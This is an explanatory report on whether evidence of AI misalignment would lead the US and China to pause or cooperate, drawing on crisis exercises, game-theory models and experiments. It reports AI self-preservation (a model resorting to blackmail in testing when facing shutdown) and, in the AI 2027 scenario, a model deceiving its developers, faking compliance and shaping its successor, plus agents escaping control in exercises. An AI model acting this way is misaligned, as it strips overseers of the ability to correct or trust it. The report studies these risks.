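# Whether evidence of AI misalignment makes rival states cooperate in crisis exercises

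## The question, the exercises and the terms

For some years, research groups have run war games and tabletop exercises to study how governments might behave as artificial intelligence (AI) becomes more capable. Many of these exercises concern the United States and China, and in some of them the players learn that an AI system is acting against its developers' intentions or has escaped their control. Some people hope that such news, if it came in reality, would persuade the two countries to stop racing. In a race, each rival develops advanced AI as fast as it can for fear that the other will get there first. The exercises are among the few places where anyone has watched people decide whether to stop racing, even in a simulation.

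In the simplest scenario, a team of US officials learns that the country's leading AI system may be misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend. China has no system as good, but US intelligence believes China is only months behind. Stopping to investigate would use up some of the US lead, but if the officials carry on, the next system may be impossible to correct.

A well-known version of this dilemma comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in 2025. *Cold War lessons for an Age of Superintelligence* (Pethokoukis, 2025) summarises its turning point. In late October 2027, the most advanced American model deceives its creators, manipulates its outputs to look compliant, and secretly begins planning to make its successor like itself. A committee of people from government and industry must then decide whether to halt and reassess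 or press on. The scenario has an ending for each choice, one catastrophic and one cautiously hopeful, and China does not stop in either.

American officials do talk as though the US has such a lead and must not lose it. Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), a podcast on US-China relations, played clips in which Treasury Secretary Bessent described China as second in AI and "trailing substantially", and Interior Secretary Burgum said that the US "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". Such a lead gives a country time to check its own systems, but the country would give up the lead by doing so.

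### Five responses

The officials in the example have at least five courses open to them.

- They can pause: halt or delay the development or deployment of advanced AI, alone or by agreement with China. A pause by one side costs it part of its lead for as long as the other side keeps working.
- They can share the information, telling Beijing what they have found. This need not cost any time, but it reveals a weakness and perhaps technical details as well, and Beijing may take the message for a trick.
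- They can seek joint verification, which means arrangements by which each side can check the other's claims about its AI systems or its compliance with a deal.
- They can discount the evidence and race on. Some officials would do this because they thought the signs were a false alarm, and others because they believed the signs but feared a Chinese lead more.
- They can attack the rival's programme, by sabotage, cyberattack or force. This one is easy to leave off a list drawn up by people who hope for cooperation, but players in some games have chosen it.

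Fear of a misaligned AI can lead one official to propose inspections and another to propose sabotage. Nonzero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* reports an argument that the US can be cautious about its own AI only if China cannot exploit the delay. On that argument, the US could prevent China from doing so either with an enforceable and verifiable treaty or with measures to "degrade, deter, disrupt" China's ability to build AI. A government could also take more than one of the five courses at once. It could, for example, pause its own most dangerous project and attack China's in the same week.

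The courses also differ in how much a player gives up within the game by choosing them. Using three months of the American lead for a pause, or letting Chinese inspectors into an American data centre, is better evidence of willingness to cooperate than saying that the US should talk to China, because a player who says that has given up nothing yet.

### Misalignment, loss of control and warning signs

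An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, for example, the developers want a compliant research assistant, but the model works towards a successor that will share its own aims. A system can be misaligned without being malicious or having harmed anyone.

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. In Robot Insurgency, a scenario the research organisation RAND wrote for its exercises, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) spread through the world's digital infrastructure and damage economies and armed forces. Nobody knows why the agents are doing this, and nobody can recall them.

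Developers may still control a misaligned system if they notice the problem and can switch it off. Control can also fail without misalignment. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety group Apollo Research, distinguish misalignment from what they call pure malfunctions, which they expect might still happen occasionally even if researchers solved the alignment problem. The difference could matter a good deal between rivals. If an American system fails because of a flaw in methods that China also uses, Chinese officials have reason to worry about their own systems. If it fails because of an engineering mistake at one American company, they may reasonably conclude that the problem is confined to the United States.

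Governments and researchers have not settled on one definition of loss of control. Stix and colleagues compared several definitions and found disagreement on basic points, including whether control must be lost permanently. The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities in AI safety, describes systems operating outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". The definition in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily imply that the loss is irreversible. A bill by the US senators Hawley and Blumenthal is broader still and includes systems that behave contrary to the instructions of their designers or operators. An AI agent that ignored an order and was switched off an hour later could therefore meet the bill's definition but not the Singapore Consensus's. Governments using different definitions could disagree about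 whether the same event was a loss of control.

Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as an event can be, such as human extinction. An exercise about cooperation needs two governments that can still act, so its scenario has to stop short of strict loss of control.

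A warning sign is evidence, short of catastrophe, that an AI system is misaligned or escaping control. In one real example, Pethokoukis noted that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, had resorted to blackmail in testing when faced with its own fictional termination. The situation was staged, so nobody was hurt and people could argue over what the behaviour meant.

Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, list deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication (a system copying itself without human help) among the warning signs that researchers have already identified in advanced models. They also report no clear consensus on which signs best predict a loss of control, and say that industry safety frameworks lack clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.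 Models may also behave differently in tests than in use, so a test can produce a false alarm or false reassurance. An official who wants to discount a warning will therefore usually have technical grounds for doing so.

### How a tabletop exercise works

A tabletop exercise is a discussion or role-play in which participants respond to an unfolding scenario. A facilitator runs it and, in many designs, decides the results of the players' moves. People often call these exercises "war games", though that term fits best when opposing sides move against each other.

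Robot Insurgency is a convenient example because its design is simple. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of it with different participants. Each exercise in the series lasts two hours and requires no preparation. RAND chooses the 10 to 16 participants for their careers and knowledge. In Robot Insurgency, they play the members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who chairs the meeting. Players represent the interests of their assigned post but do not have to imitate anyone who has held it.

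The scenario then runs over two turns. In the first, a subject-matter expert briefs the players on a massive cyberattack. The government is struggling with attribution, which means establishing whether a state, a criminal group or an AI system acting on its own caused an incident. The players ask questions, discuss courses of action proposed by their fictional staffs, and make a recommendation to the president. The second turn is set about a week later. The players learn from an update that uncontrolled AI agents caused the attack, and they advise the president again. Notetakers record the discussion, and the researchers look for common themes across the runs.

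Exercises differ in how the results of players' moves are decided. A facilitator may judge what a move would plausibly achieve, written rules or dice may determine the result, or the designers may have fixed the next turn beforehand. RAND wrote the Robot Insurgency scenario in advance, so players receive the same news about the AI agents in the second turn whatever they recommended in the first. All the players take the roles of American officials, so if they recommend a joint response with China, no one decides how China responds. In a game with a Chinese team, that team could accept the proposal, refuse it or lie. Such design choices can affect what players do as much as the evidence they are given, which is one of several weaknesses of exercises as a guide to real crises.

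### Three levels of evidence

The exercises differ in what players know about the AI, so it would be a mistake to lump the results together. At the weakest level of evidence, players know of a general risk that advanced AI might become misaligned, but nothing has happened to suggest that a particular system is dangerous now.

An ambiguous sign is a specific event that misalignment would explain but that something else might explain too. The cyberattack in the first turn of Robot Insurgency is an example. A test in which a model lied to its developers would be another, if the developers could not agree on whether the model would lie outside the test.

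At the strongest level, the players have a confirmed loss of control, as in the second turn of the same exercise. Confirmation is unusually easy to get in a game, because players learn the culprit from the update and can treat that as settled. A real government would depend on analysts working from incomplete data, with no agreed threshold for confirmation, and might have only ambiguous signs for most of a crisis.

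The two governments may also have different levels of evidence about the same event. Suppose that American engineers have proof that their own system has escaped, while Chinese officials have only a statement from the United States, a rival that would gain if China slowed down. The escape is then confirmed for Washington but remains an ambiguous sign for Beijing until China can check the claim itself.

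### The hope and the doubt

People who hope for cooperation argue that an AI system outside anyone's control threatens both countries, whichever of them built it. If both governments saw good evidence of that danger, each would have a selfish reason to stop as long as the other did.

Skeptics answer that neither government can observe the other's laboratories well enough to know whether the other has stopped. A government may therefore fully believe the warning and still keep racing.

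Which of the two fears prevails depends on what each side stands to gain or lose from each outcome. Root (2026) models this problem as a series of formal games in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. Kokotajlo's team has since turned the hope into a story, *AI 2040: Plan A*. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the US and China agree to a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI systems improve AI at an ever faster pace. Superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, then arrives in 2040 instead of within the next few years. Because the ban is verified, the story assumes a solution to the problem that the doubters raise.

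Vice President JD Vance gave the clearest official statement of this doubt. In May 2025 the columnist Ross Douthat interviewed him for the New York Times podcast episode *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*. Vance said he had read *AI 2027*. Douthat asked whether the US government would be able to pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. As Pethokoukis reproduces the exchange, Vance answered that he did not know, because of the arms race. If the US paused, he asked, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" He said Americans might then find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

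Vance did not refuse outright. Douthat had asked about something like an ambiguous sign of misalignment in an American system, and Vance replied with a question about China without disputing that the sign might be real. Stronger evidence of misalignment would therefore not have resolved his worry by itself, but a reliable way of knowing that China had stopped might have. However, he was answering a hypothetical question in an interview, and his answer had no consequences for him either way.

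### The three families of exercises

Most of the evidence comes from three groups of exercises. The oldest is Intelligence Rising, a strategy game first developed in 2018 to let participants explore plausible AI futures. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) covers 43 games and almost 200 hours of play. Its findings are based on what the game's three senior facilitators said in structured interviews.

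The second family of exercises is RAND's Day After AGI series. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a contested term that on one common definition means AI able to do every intellectual task at least as well as a human. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* says it has run hundreds of simulations, but its published reports cover far fewer. They include the four runs of Robot Insurgency and a scenario called Two Moonshots, which is described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025). RAND uses the series to identify the issues American officials would have to make sense of in an AI crisis, and the capabilities and plans they would wish they had. It did not design the series to measure whether rivals cooperate, so any evidence on that question is incidental.

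The third family of exercises comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. A person plays the AI, so a misaligned AI can deceive the human players or bargain with them in response to what they do.

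## When a shared fear of AI should stop a race

The hope for cooperation rests on self-interest. The more likely a race is to end in a loss of control, the less a government should expect to gain from winning it. If the risk is high enough, the government would rather nobody built the most advanced AI than build it first.

People who want to keep racing usually assume a different situation, in which each side does better by carrying on, whatever the other does. They argue that both sides might like to stop, but if one side doesn't build AI, the other will, and that would be worse. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sets out this argument in order to dispute it.

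Either description can be correct, depending on how dangerous the race is and how much each side would lose by coming second.

### A worked example

The following example and its numbers are invented for this report. Two states each choose whether to race or pause, without seeing the other's choice. Winning is worth 1, and a rival's win is worth −1. A loss of control is worth −10 to both. If both pause, each gets 0.

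Let p be the chance that racing ends in a loss of control. For now, p is the same whether one state races or both do. If both race and nobody loses control, each has an even chance of winning. A state that pauses while the other races cannot win.

A state that races alone wins with probability 1 − p and suffers a loss of control with probability p. Its expected payoff is (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−10) = 1 − 11p. The expected payoff for the state that paused is (1 − p) × (−1) + p × (−10) = −1 − 9p. If both race, the chances of winning and losing cancel out, and each has an expected payoff of −10p.

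| Situation of a state | Expected payoff | If p = 0.02 | If p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both states pause | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races and the rival pauses | 1 − 11p | 0.78 | −2.3 |
| It pauses and the rival races | −1 − 9p | −1.18 | −3.7 |
| Both states race | −10p | −0.2 | −3.0 |

If the rival pauses, racing is better only when 1 − 11p is above zero, meaning p is below 1/11, or about 9 percent. If the rival races, racing is better at any p below 1, because −10p is then higher than −1 − 9p. Even a very frightened state should therefore race against a racing rival, since in this example pausing alone would not make anybody safer.

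When p is below 1/11, then, racing is best whatever the rival does. Yet both states would be better off pausing together, which gives each 0, than racing each other, which gives each −10p. This is a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement to pause is fragile because each side gains by breaking it, even if it is sure the other will comply.

Above 1/11, pausing is best if the rival pauses, and racing is best only if the rival races. This is a stag hunt, named after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together. Each may go after a hare instead if he doubts that the other will stay at his post. Similarly, the only remaining reason for either state to race is fear that the other is racing.

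Evidence of misalignment that moved both governments from p = 0.05 to p = 0.3 would therefore change the game they were in, but it would not be enough to make them stop, because each would still need some confidence that the other would pause. With these payoffs, a state should pause if it thinks the chance that its rival will pause is above (1 − p)/(10p). That threshold is 90 percent at p = 0.1 but only 23 percent at p = 0.3, so a state that fears AI this much can have good reason to pause even if it thinks its rival probably won't.

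How sure a state must be that its rival will pause also depends on how bad it thinks losing would be. Vice President Vance, who worried about Americans being enslaved, would presumably value a Chinese victory at well below −1. If a rival's victory were worth −10, as bad as a loss of control, a state with p = 0.3 would have to be 63 percent sure that its rival would pause.

### When only one side is afraid

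So far the two states have agreed about the danger. Suppose instead that one believes p is 0.02 and the other believes it is 0.3.

The unworried state races because it expects 0.78 from racing if its rival pauses, compared with 0 from pausing, and it also prefers racing if its rival races. The worried state would much rather that both paused. But if it understands its rival's view, it expects the rival to race whatever it does, which leaves it with −3.0 from racing or −3.7 from pausing. So it races too, even though it believes the race has a 30 percent chance of ending in catastrophe.

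The worried state could try to change its rival's mind, but the rival would have reason to doubt the warning, because the worried state would gain if the rival slowed down. Karl Mueller argues in his contribution to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whatever the technical facts are. In the example, both states race because one believes the danger is small, and they would do so even if that belief were wrong.

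The result changes if one racer alone is less dangerous than two. This seems plausible, because a laboratory with a competitor close behind may take fewer precautions, and two projects mean two systems that might escape. Suppose the worried state puts the danger at 30 percent if both race but at 15 percent if only the rival does. Pausing then gives it −2.35, against −3.0 for racing, so it pauses and lets the unworried state race alone. It would also pause if it put the lone racer's danger at any other level below about 22 percent.

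A pause of this kind makes a catastrophe less likely, but the other side has given up nothing in return. In an exercise, a team that stopped for this reason could easily pass for a success of cooperation. (In one of the AI Futures Project's games, too, only China was worried.)

Two states that agreed about the danger could also end up in a game of chicken, in which each wants the other to be the one that stops. If the danger is 8 percent when one state races and 20 percent when both do, racing alone gives a state 0.12, slightly more than the 0 it gets when both pause. But if its rival races, it does better by pausing (−1.72) than by racing (−2.0). Each state then has a reason to look more reckless than it is, hoping the other will stop.

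### Thresholds in the published models

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, found much the same threshold without choosing particular numbers. In their RAND model, two countries each develop AGI at either a baseline or an accelerated pace. The country that develops it first receives A, the other receives B, and both lose c if either accelerated. A country at the baseline pace has a chance x, below one half, of beating one that accelerates.

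Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, and being first instead of second is worth A − B. The gain from accelerating is therefore (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain exceeds c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, but if c is larger, they are in a stag hunt, which is a coordination game. A warning sign could help by raising c, and a deal to share the benefits of AGI would also help by narrowing the gap between A and B.

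In a second version of the model, the countries choose again in every round until one of them builds AGI. Repetition often helps cooperation, because each side can punish cheating later. Abraham and colleagues consider a bargain in which a single violation sends both countries back to accelerated development permanently. But the game ends when AGI arrives. If that is likely to happen in the current round, there may be no later round in which to punish a violation, so the threat deters much less. By that logic, a warning sign in the last months of a race would come when an agreement was hardest to sustain.

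Root, in the RAND games mentioned earlier, similarly concludes that adding cumulative risks such as misalignment could create conditions for cooperation.

Abraham and colleagues treat the two countries as equals, but one country is usually ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint without peer review, models a race in which one country has a lead. In the model, a state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A state that "pauses" takes every precaution, which slows it down, but it can still win and would then win safely. The model measures the harm from a catastrophe, C, as a multiple of the value of a safe win.

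Roussel and colleagues' formulas give two thresholds if the two states are evenly matched, the loser gets nothing, and the more capable side usually wins (the lowest level of technological uncertainty they plot).

- Below a C of about 1.6, both states race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if the other does, as in a stag hunt.
- Above about 8.9, each pauses even if the other races. Its own caution makes it less likely that the first superintelligence will be a dangerous one, so pausing is worthwhile even alone.

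If one state is far enough ahead to win 88 percent of the time when both follow the same policy, it will pause whatever its rival does once C is above about 1.4, because caution only slightly reduces its chance of winning. The laggard has more to gain by rushing, so it keeps racing against a paused leader until C reaches about 3.6. Between those values, only the leader pauses, even though both states hold exactly the same view of the danger. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "Subversion", and it is close to what Vance feared from an American pause.

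Another formal model, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, gives somewhat more reason for hope about laggards. In it, a lagging state waits until it has caught up with the leader before deploying a risky technology, if the two are only moderately hostile or its own capability is low. The hostility between two countries and the gap in their capabilities may therefore matter as much as how frightened they are.

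Roussel and colleagues also argue that people increasingly see losing control of AI as a serious harm. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit on AI safety and the safety institutes that governments have founded since. These show concern, but none required a government to give up its lead in AI, so they are weak evidence of what a government would do in a crisis. In the model, C is also an objective quantity that both states know. Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs to future work, and Abraham and colleagues list them as a limitation.

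### Turning the case for racing against itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) make the strongest claim for cooperation. They start from the racing advocates' own premise that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. If that is true, they argue, a race is far more dangerous than its advocates admit.

They argue that a nuclear-armed rival that expected to be permanently at America's mercy might attack the project before it was finished. They also think a successful American project could destroy liberal democracy at home, because whoever controlled the system would have overwhelming power over the rest of the country.

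An AI system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat the country that built it, so losing control of it would threaten that country's survival. The first builder would get a decisive advantage only if capabilities improved too fast for others to catch up. Such rapid improvement would also leave researchers very little time to develop methods of control. A state that expects a decisive advantage from building the system first should therefore also expect loss of control to be more damaging and more likely.

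Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should show restraint if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. They therefore think verification could be good enough even if it is far from perfect.

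They recognise that a state can believe in the danger and still race. In one of their examples, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will go ahead, which it considers as bad as losing control, however the Chinese project turns out. A government concerned with its own survival would then build the system. If it could be confident that China had stopped, the 20 percent would shrink and it would prefer to hold back.

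The argument applies less well to officials who do not accept its starting point. Many American officials want a general lead over China for economic and military reasons, without expecting one decisive invention. Katzke and Futerman themselves note that this was the dominant view in US politics when they wrote. An official who holds it may see both a smaller prize and a smaller danger, and could reasonably think that the country is still in a prisoner's dilemma. Their argument also depends on both governments being rational and well informed, so it barely applies to a race in which only one of them is afraid.

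### How more information can make a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that knowing more could make rivals behave less safely.

In the model, each team has a capability level and chooses how much safety to keep. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. A disaster is more likely the more safety the winner gave up. A setting called enmity determines how much each team minds losing. At maximum enmity, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

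In one case of the model, two teams are at maximum enmity, and their capabilities are spread evenly over a range twice as wide as the most a team could gain by dropping all precautions. The model's formulas give a risk of disaster of zero if neither team knows its own capability or the other's, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if each knows both. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate, and teams that know they are nearly equal both have a reason to reduce precautions.

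*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) qualified this result by adding luck, so that the team with the best score usually wins but may not. Learning a rival's capability then leads a state to compete less if the gap is wide and more if it is narrow. Open information about capabilities is therefore safer than secrecy, unless the race is so decisive that even a small lead almost guarantees victory.

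Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build its own missiles. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 intercontinental missiles, compared with its own 40. The researchers suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly revealing its real capabilities. The case fits their model but does not test it, because they chose it as an illustration.

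Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the losing state's precautions affect the danger. States then took less care, because each received only part of the benefit of its own caution. In the payoff table, a second source of danger gave the worried state a reason to pause. The results differ partly because both states in their model compete to the end and choose only how careful to be, whereas a state in the table can stop altogether.

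In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Sarah Kreps argues that uncertainty about rivals' progress is the main danger, and that a faster, more transparent race might be more stable. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed itself makes companies and countries neglect safety. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, transparency has the stabilizing effect Kreps hopes for when the gap between rivals is wide or luck matters a good deal, but in a close and decisive race it can worsen the neglect of safety that Brundage fears.

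None of this shows that evidence of misalignment makes a race more dangerous. The information in these models concerns how capable each side is, and everybody already knows how risky it is to neglect safety. Evidence of misalignment is information about that risk. In practice, though, the same evidence may reveal both risk and capability. If American officials showed Beijing an AI system that had deceived its developers, Beijing would learn that the system was dangerous and also advanced enough to deceive them. Beijing might conclude that it should slow down, or that it was further behind than it had thought.

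### Experiments with a shared catastrophe

States in a formal model act to maximize their payoffs, but real people may not. Two experiments on climate cooperation tested how groups behave when they can lose real money together.

Milinski and colleagues (2008), in *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change*, put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the group collected €120, an average of €20 each, its members kept the rest of their money. If it fell short, they risked losing everything they had left. They knew the probability of that loss from the start, and it was 90 percent for ten of the groups, 50 percent for another ten and 10 percent for the last ten.

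Five of the ten groups reached the target when the risk was 90 percent, one did at 50 percent, and none did at 10 percent. The failures at 10 percent were reasonable, since a student who paid nothing would keep €36 on average, compared with €20 for paying a fair share. At 90 percent the same student would keep only €4 on average, yet half the groups still failed, most of them narrowly, although everyone would have gained by succeeding.

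Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty*, studied what happens when nobody knows where the danger begins. Players in groups of ten could each contribute up to 20 tokens. If the group's total fell below a threshold, every member lost €15. Before contributing, players proposed a group target and made nonbinding pledges of their own contributions.

When everyone knew the threshold was 150 tokens, most groups avoided the catastrophe. They also did well when the threshold was certain but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 tokens, cooperation collapsed. Players still made pledges but gave less than they had promised.

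The incentives explain the collapse. The more expensive tokens cost €1 each. In a group exactly at a known threshold, a player who held one back would save €1 and lose €15. With the uncertain threshold, holding one back still saved €1 but raised the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point, an average loss of about 15 cents for that player. The player also lost the 5 cents that every token paid to each member, bringing the total loss to about 20 cents. Each player therefore did better by giving less, which put the group back in a prisoner's dilemma.

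The lesson about uncertain thresholds probably applies to AI. Nobody knows how capable AI would have to be for people to lose control of it, and researchers don't agree on which warning signs best predict that. Rival governments can therefore each tell themselves that one more training run adds only a little risk. Milinski and colleagues' results suggest that clearer evidence of a high probability of disaster would help, but that some groups would fail to prevent it even then.

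Other features of the experiments apply less well to governments. The students got the probabilities from an experimenter with no reason to mislead them, while a government may hear about the danger from its main rival. In the experiment by Milinski and colleagues, the students could see what the others had paid after every round, but governments cannot observe each other's laboratories as easily. Two governments do have fewer partners to watch than students in a group of six or ten, and in most versions of Armstrong and colleagues' model, fewer competitors mean less danger. But a student who withheld money gained only a few euros and no power over the rest of the group, whereas a state that keeps racing while its rival pauses may hope to dominate that rival permanently.

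## Intelligence Rising: 43 games of a race to advanced AI

Players of Intelligence Rising compete in a race like the ones in the formal models, against opponents who can bargain, cheat and attack. The game began after Shahar Avin, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), took part in a three-person role-play about AI in Oxford in 2017. According to CSER's introduction to the game, *Intelligence Rising*, the role-play "did not end well". Avin developed the idea with Ross Gruetzemacher and James Fox, and the three described an early version in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019). They wanted the game to educate players, raise awareness and explore possible futures.

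The teams compete to build radically transformative AI (RTAI), the most advanced AI in the game. RTAI would change society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. The race ends when somebody deploys it.

### How the game works

The standard game has four teams, usually of two or three people each. Two play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies, typically an American one such as Alphabet or Microsoft and a Chinese one such as Tencent or Baidu. Each turn represents two years, and a game of about four hours often covers ten to fourteen years.

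Each turn, the teams negotiate, and then each team chooses two actions and assigns its AI researchers to projects. An action can be anything the players think of, from a visa programme for scientists to a naval blockade. The teams choose without knowing the others' choices, and the facilitator resolves all the moves together. A team can keep some moves secret, but the game's introductory slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, require at least one of the two actions to be public.

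What a team can achieve depends on its military strength (hard power), influence (soft power), cyber power and budget. The facilitator rolls six-sided dice for actions that might fail, and each five or six counts as a success.

A "technology tree" sets out which AI advances depend on which others. It has two lanes, one for systems that handle language and model the world, and one for systems that learn by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. Research also makes products and capabilities available. For instance, a team that develops a general language model attracts more researchers, and the same level of the tree offers a product that earns money and an automated propaganda tool that adds soft power. The fourth and final level contains two kinds of RTAI. One is AGI, which in this game means a system that acts as an agent in pursuit of goals. The other is Comprehensive AI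 Services (CAIS), a broad collection of AI services rather than a single agent. The tree also includes safety technologies, but working on them takes researchers away from the next advance.

New applications bring "concerns", which are harms that the designers wrote into the game beforehand. Teams can use their actions to reduce them. Neglected concerns and hostile acts between the United States and China both lower a shared score for global stability. The score starts at 7 out of 10, and everyone loses if it reaches 0. In the designers' example of typical play, it has dropped to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

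When a team deploys RTAI, the facilitator judges how likely the system is to be safe, and a dice roll determines whether it is. The team wins if the system is safe, and otherwise everyone loses. Often more than one team reaches RTAI on the final turn. Each then rolls separately, and everyone loses if any of the systems is unsafe. If two teams each had a hypothetical 80 percent chance of a safe system, the chance that both systems were safe would be 64 percent.

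A team can also win without RTAI if it leads all the others by three points in hard power, soft power, cyber power or budget for a full turn. This second route mattered a great deal in the game described at the end of this section.

### Who played, and who kept the records

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* draws on 43 games that Gruetzemacher, Avin and Fox ran between September 2020 and July 2024. They had written records for 17 of the games, on a form that facilitators were encouraged to fill in after play. They also had reports to clients for about a quarter of the games. Alexander Saeri, who had not facilitated any of the games, led the three through the analysis. Each facilitator reread the forms for his own games and listed the patterns he remembered, and then the three sorted their lists into groups.

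Most of the findings are therefore recollections by people who had also designed the game, described with phrases like "usually" and "in quite a few games" and without counts. The facilitators also differed in how they ran games, including how they decided whether an advanced system was safe.

The players were unusually well informed about AI. In at least 10 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training to do so. They included staff of AI companies, insurers and think tanks, and many students. Five games were held at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to be very concerned about risks from AI. Most games took place in Britain or the United States and none in China, though eight were fully remote.

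In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree" based on newer research on how to govern the most advanced AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues left games with this feature out of the study, and the team does not appear to have published any results from them. Such results could show whether players slow down more readily when the game includes policies for doing so. The team has also surveyed players before and after games, but does not appear to have published those findings either.

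### No team delayed deployment

In almost all the games, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy RTAI the option to wait, but no team chose to delay over imminent safety concerns. Many players were already worried about AI safety when they arrived, and those who played companies often spent earlier turns telling both governments how important it was.

That no team waited in any of the 43 games is striking, but the games were too similar to count as 43 independent tests, and real companies did delay models over safety in 2026. A few games also ended before anyone reached RTAI because one side had already gained a decisive advantage, so teams may have had fewer than 43 chances to wait.

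The players who declined to wait knew of a general danger and could see which safety research was missing, but no engineer had caught the AI lying, and it had not tried to escape. Their evidence was at the weakest of the three levels set out earlier, so we can infer little from the result about how a team would respond to proof that its own system was deceiving it.

In one respect, though, these players had better information than any real government, because the rules guaranteed that an unsafe system would make everyone lose. A player could hope for a lucky roll but couldn't argue that the danger was imaginary, as an official in Washington or Beijing might. The players still took the gamble, but only a game was at stake, and a team that waited risked seeing a rival deploy first, steal its research or attack it.

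TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* reports something similar from a game its journalist watched in Paris, which does not appear to be one of the 43. The 12 players included former government officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team cut off all chip exports to China. As human-level AI came within reach, no team assigned any resources to safety research that turn. Gruetzemacher, who was running the game, warned them that a catastrophe was a matter of time under these conditions, and that working together might still give the world a chance. The teams kept racing. In the game's 2027, one team deployed a powerful model without being sure it was safe, and the model escaped human control and wiped out humanity.

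The person who would decide what happened next in the game explained the danger to the Paris players, and they still did not cooperate. But the warning was again general, and the model escaped only after its deployment, too late for anyone to act on the news. TIME also points out that the rules incorporate the designers' view that AGI is likely to arrive within a few years and to be very dangerous.

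Players did sometimes slow down earlier in the race. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that pausing development before anyone reached AGI or CAIS often prevented a catastrophe, because it left time to check that the technology was safe. They do not say how many teams paused, and they suspect that such caution is less realistic. Still, players sometimes paused early but never at the end, which fits the RAND model of a repeated race.

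Competition probably explains part of the rush. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), anonymous participants played in pairs, each representing a company and choosing between safe and unsafe development over a series of rounds. Whoever had taken the most development steps by the end won, and players who fell behind tended to turn to unsafe development. In Intelligence Rising, companies likewise put most of their research resources into basic research unrelated to safety until RTAI was close, then hurried to fill the gaps in safety or tried to get governments to pay for safety work.

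### Agreements and secret defection

Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop RTAI jointly. When one did, the facilitator could run an optional "defection check", asking each party in secret whether it would comply with the agreement or try to break it. How easily a party could cheat depended on how much effort the players had put into verification. Usually at least one party with substantial AI research of its own chose to defect.

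This is better evidence than a statement of intent, because the players had already promised to comply and were now deciding what to do when they thought no one was looking. But even if most signatories are honest, usually at least one may still defect, causing the treaty to fail. If four parties signed and each independently had an 80 percent chance of keeping its word, all four would comply in about 41 percent of games (0.8⁴), and at least one would defect in the other 59 percent.

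Companies could also be the defectors. In one example from the study, Microsoft signed a treaty against advancing the frontier before safety research was complete, then secretly advanced it anyway. American companies acted without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese companies did. An American president could therefore sincerely want a pause and still be unable to deliver one. Auditing the companies would have helped, but players rarely prioritized it.

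The check may have caused some of the cheating, because a facilitator who takes each team aside and asks whether it wants to defect reminds the team that it can. In a real government, somebody would have to propose breaking the treaty, and others could object or leak the plan.

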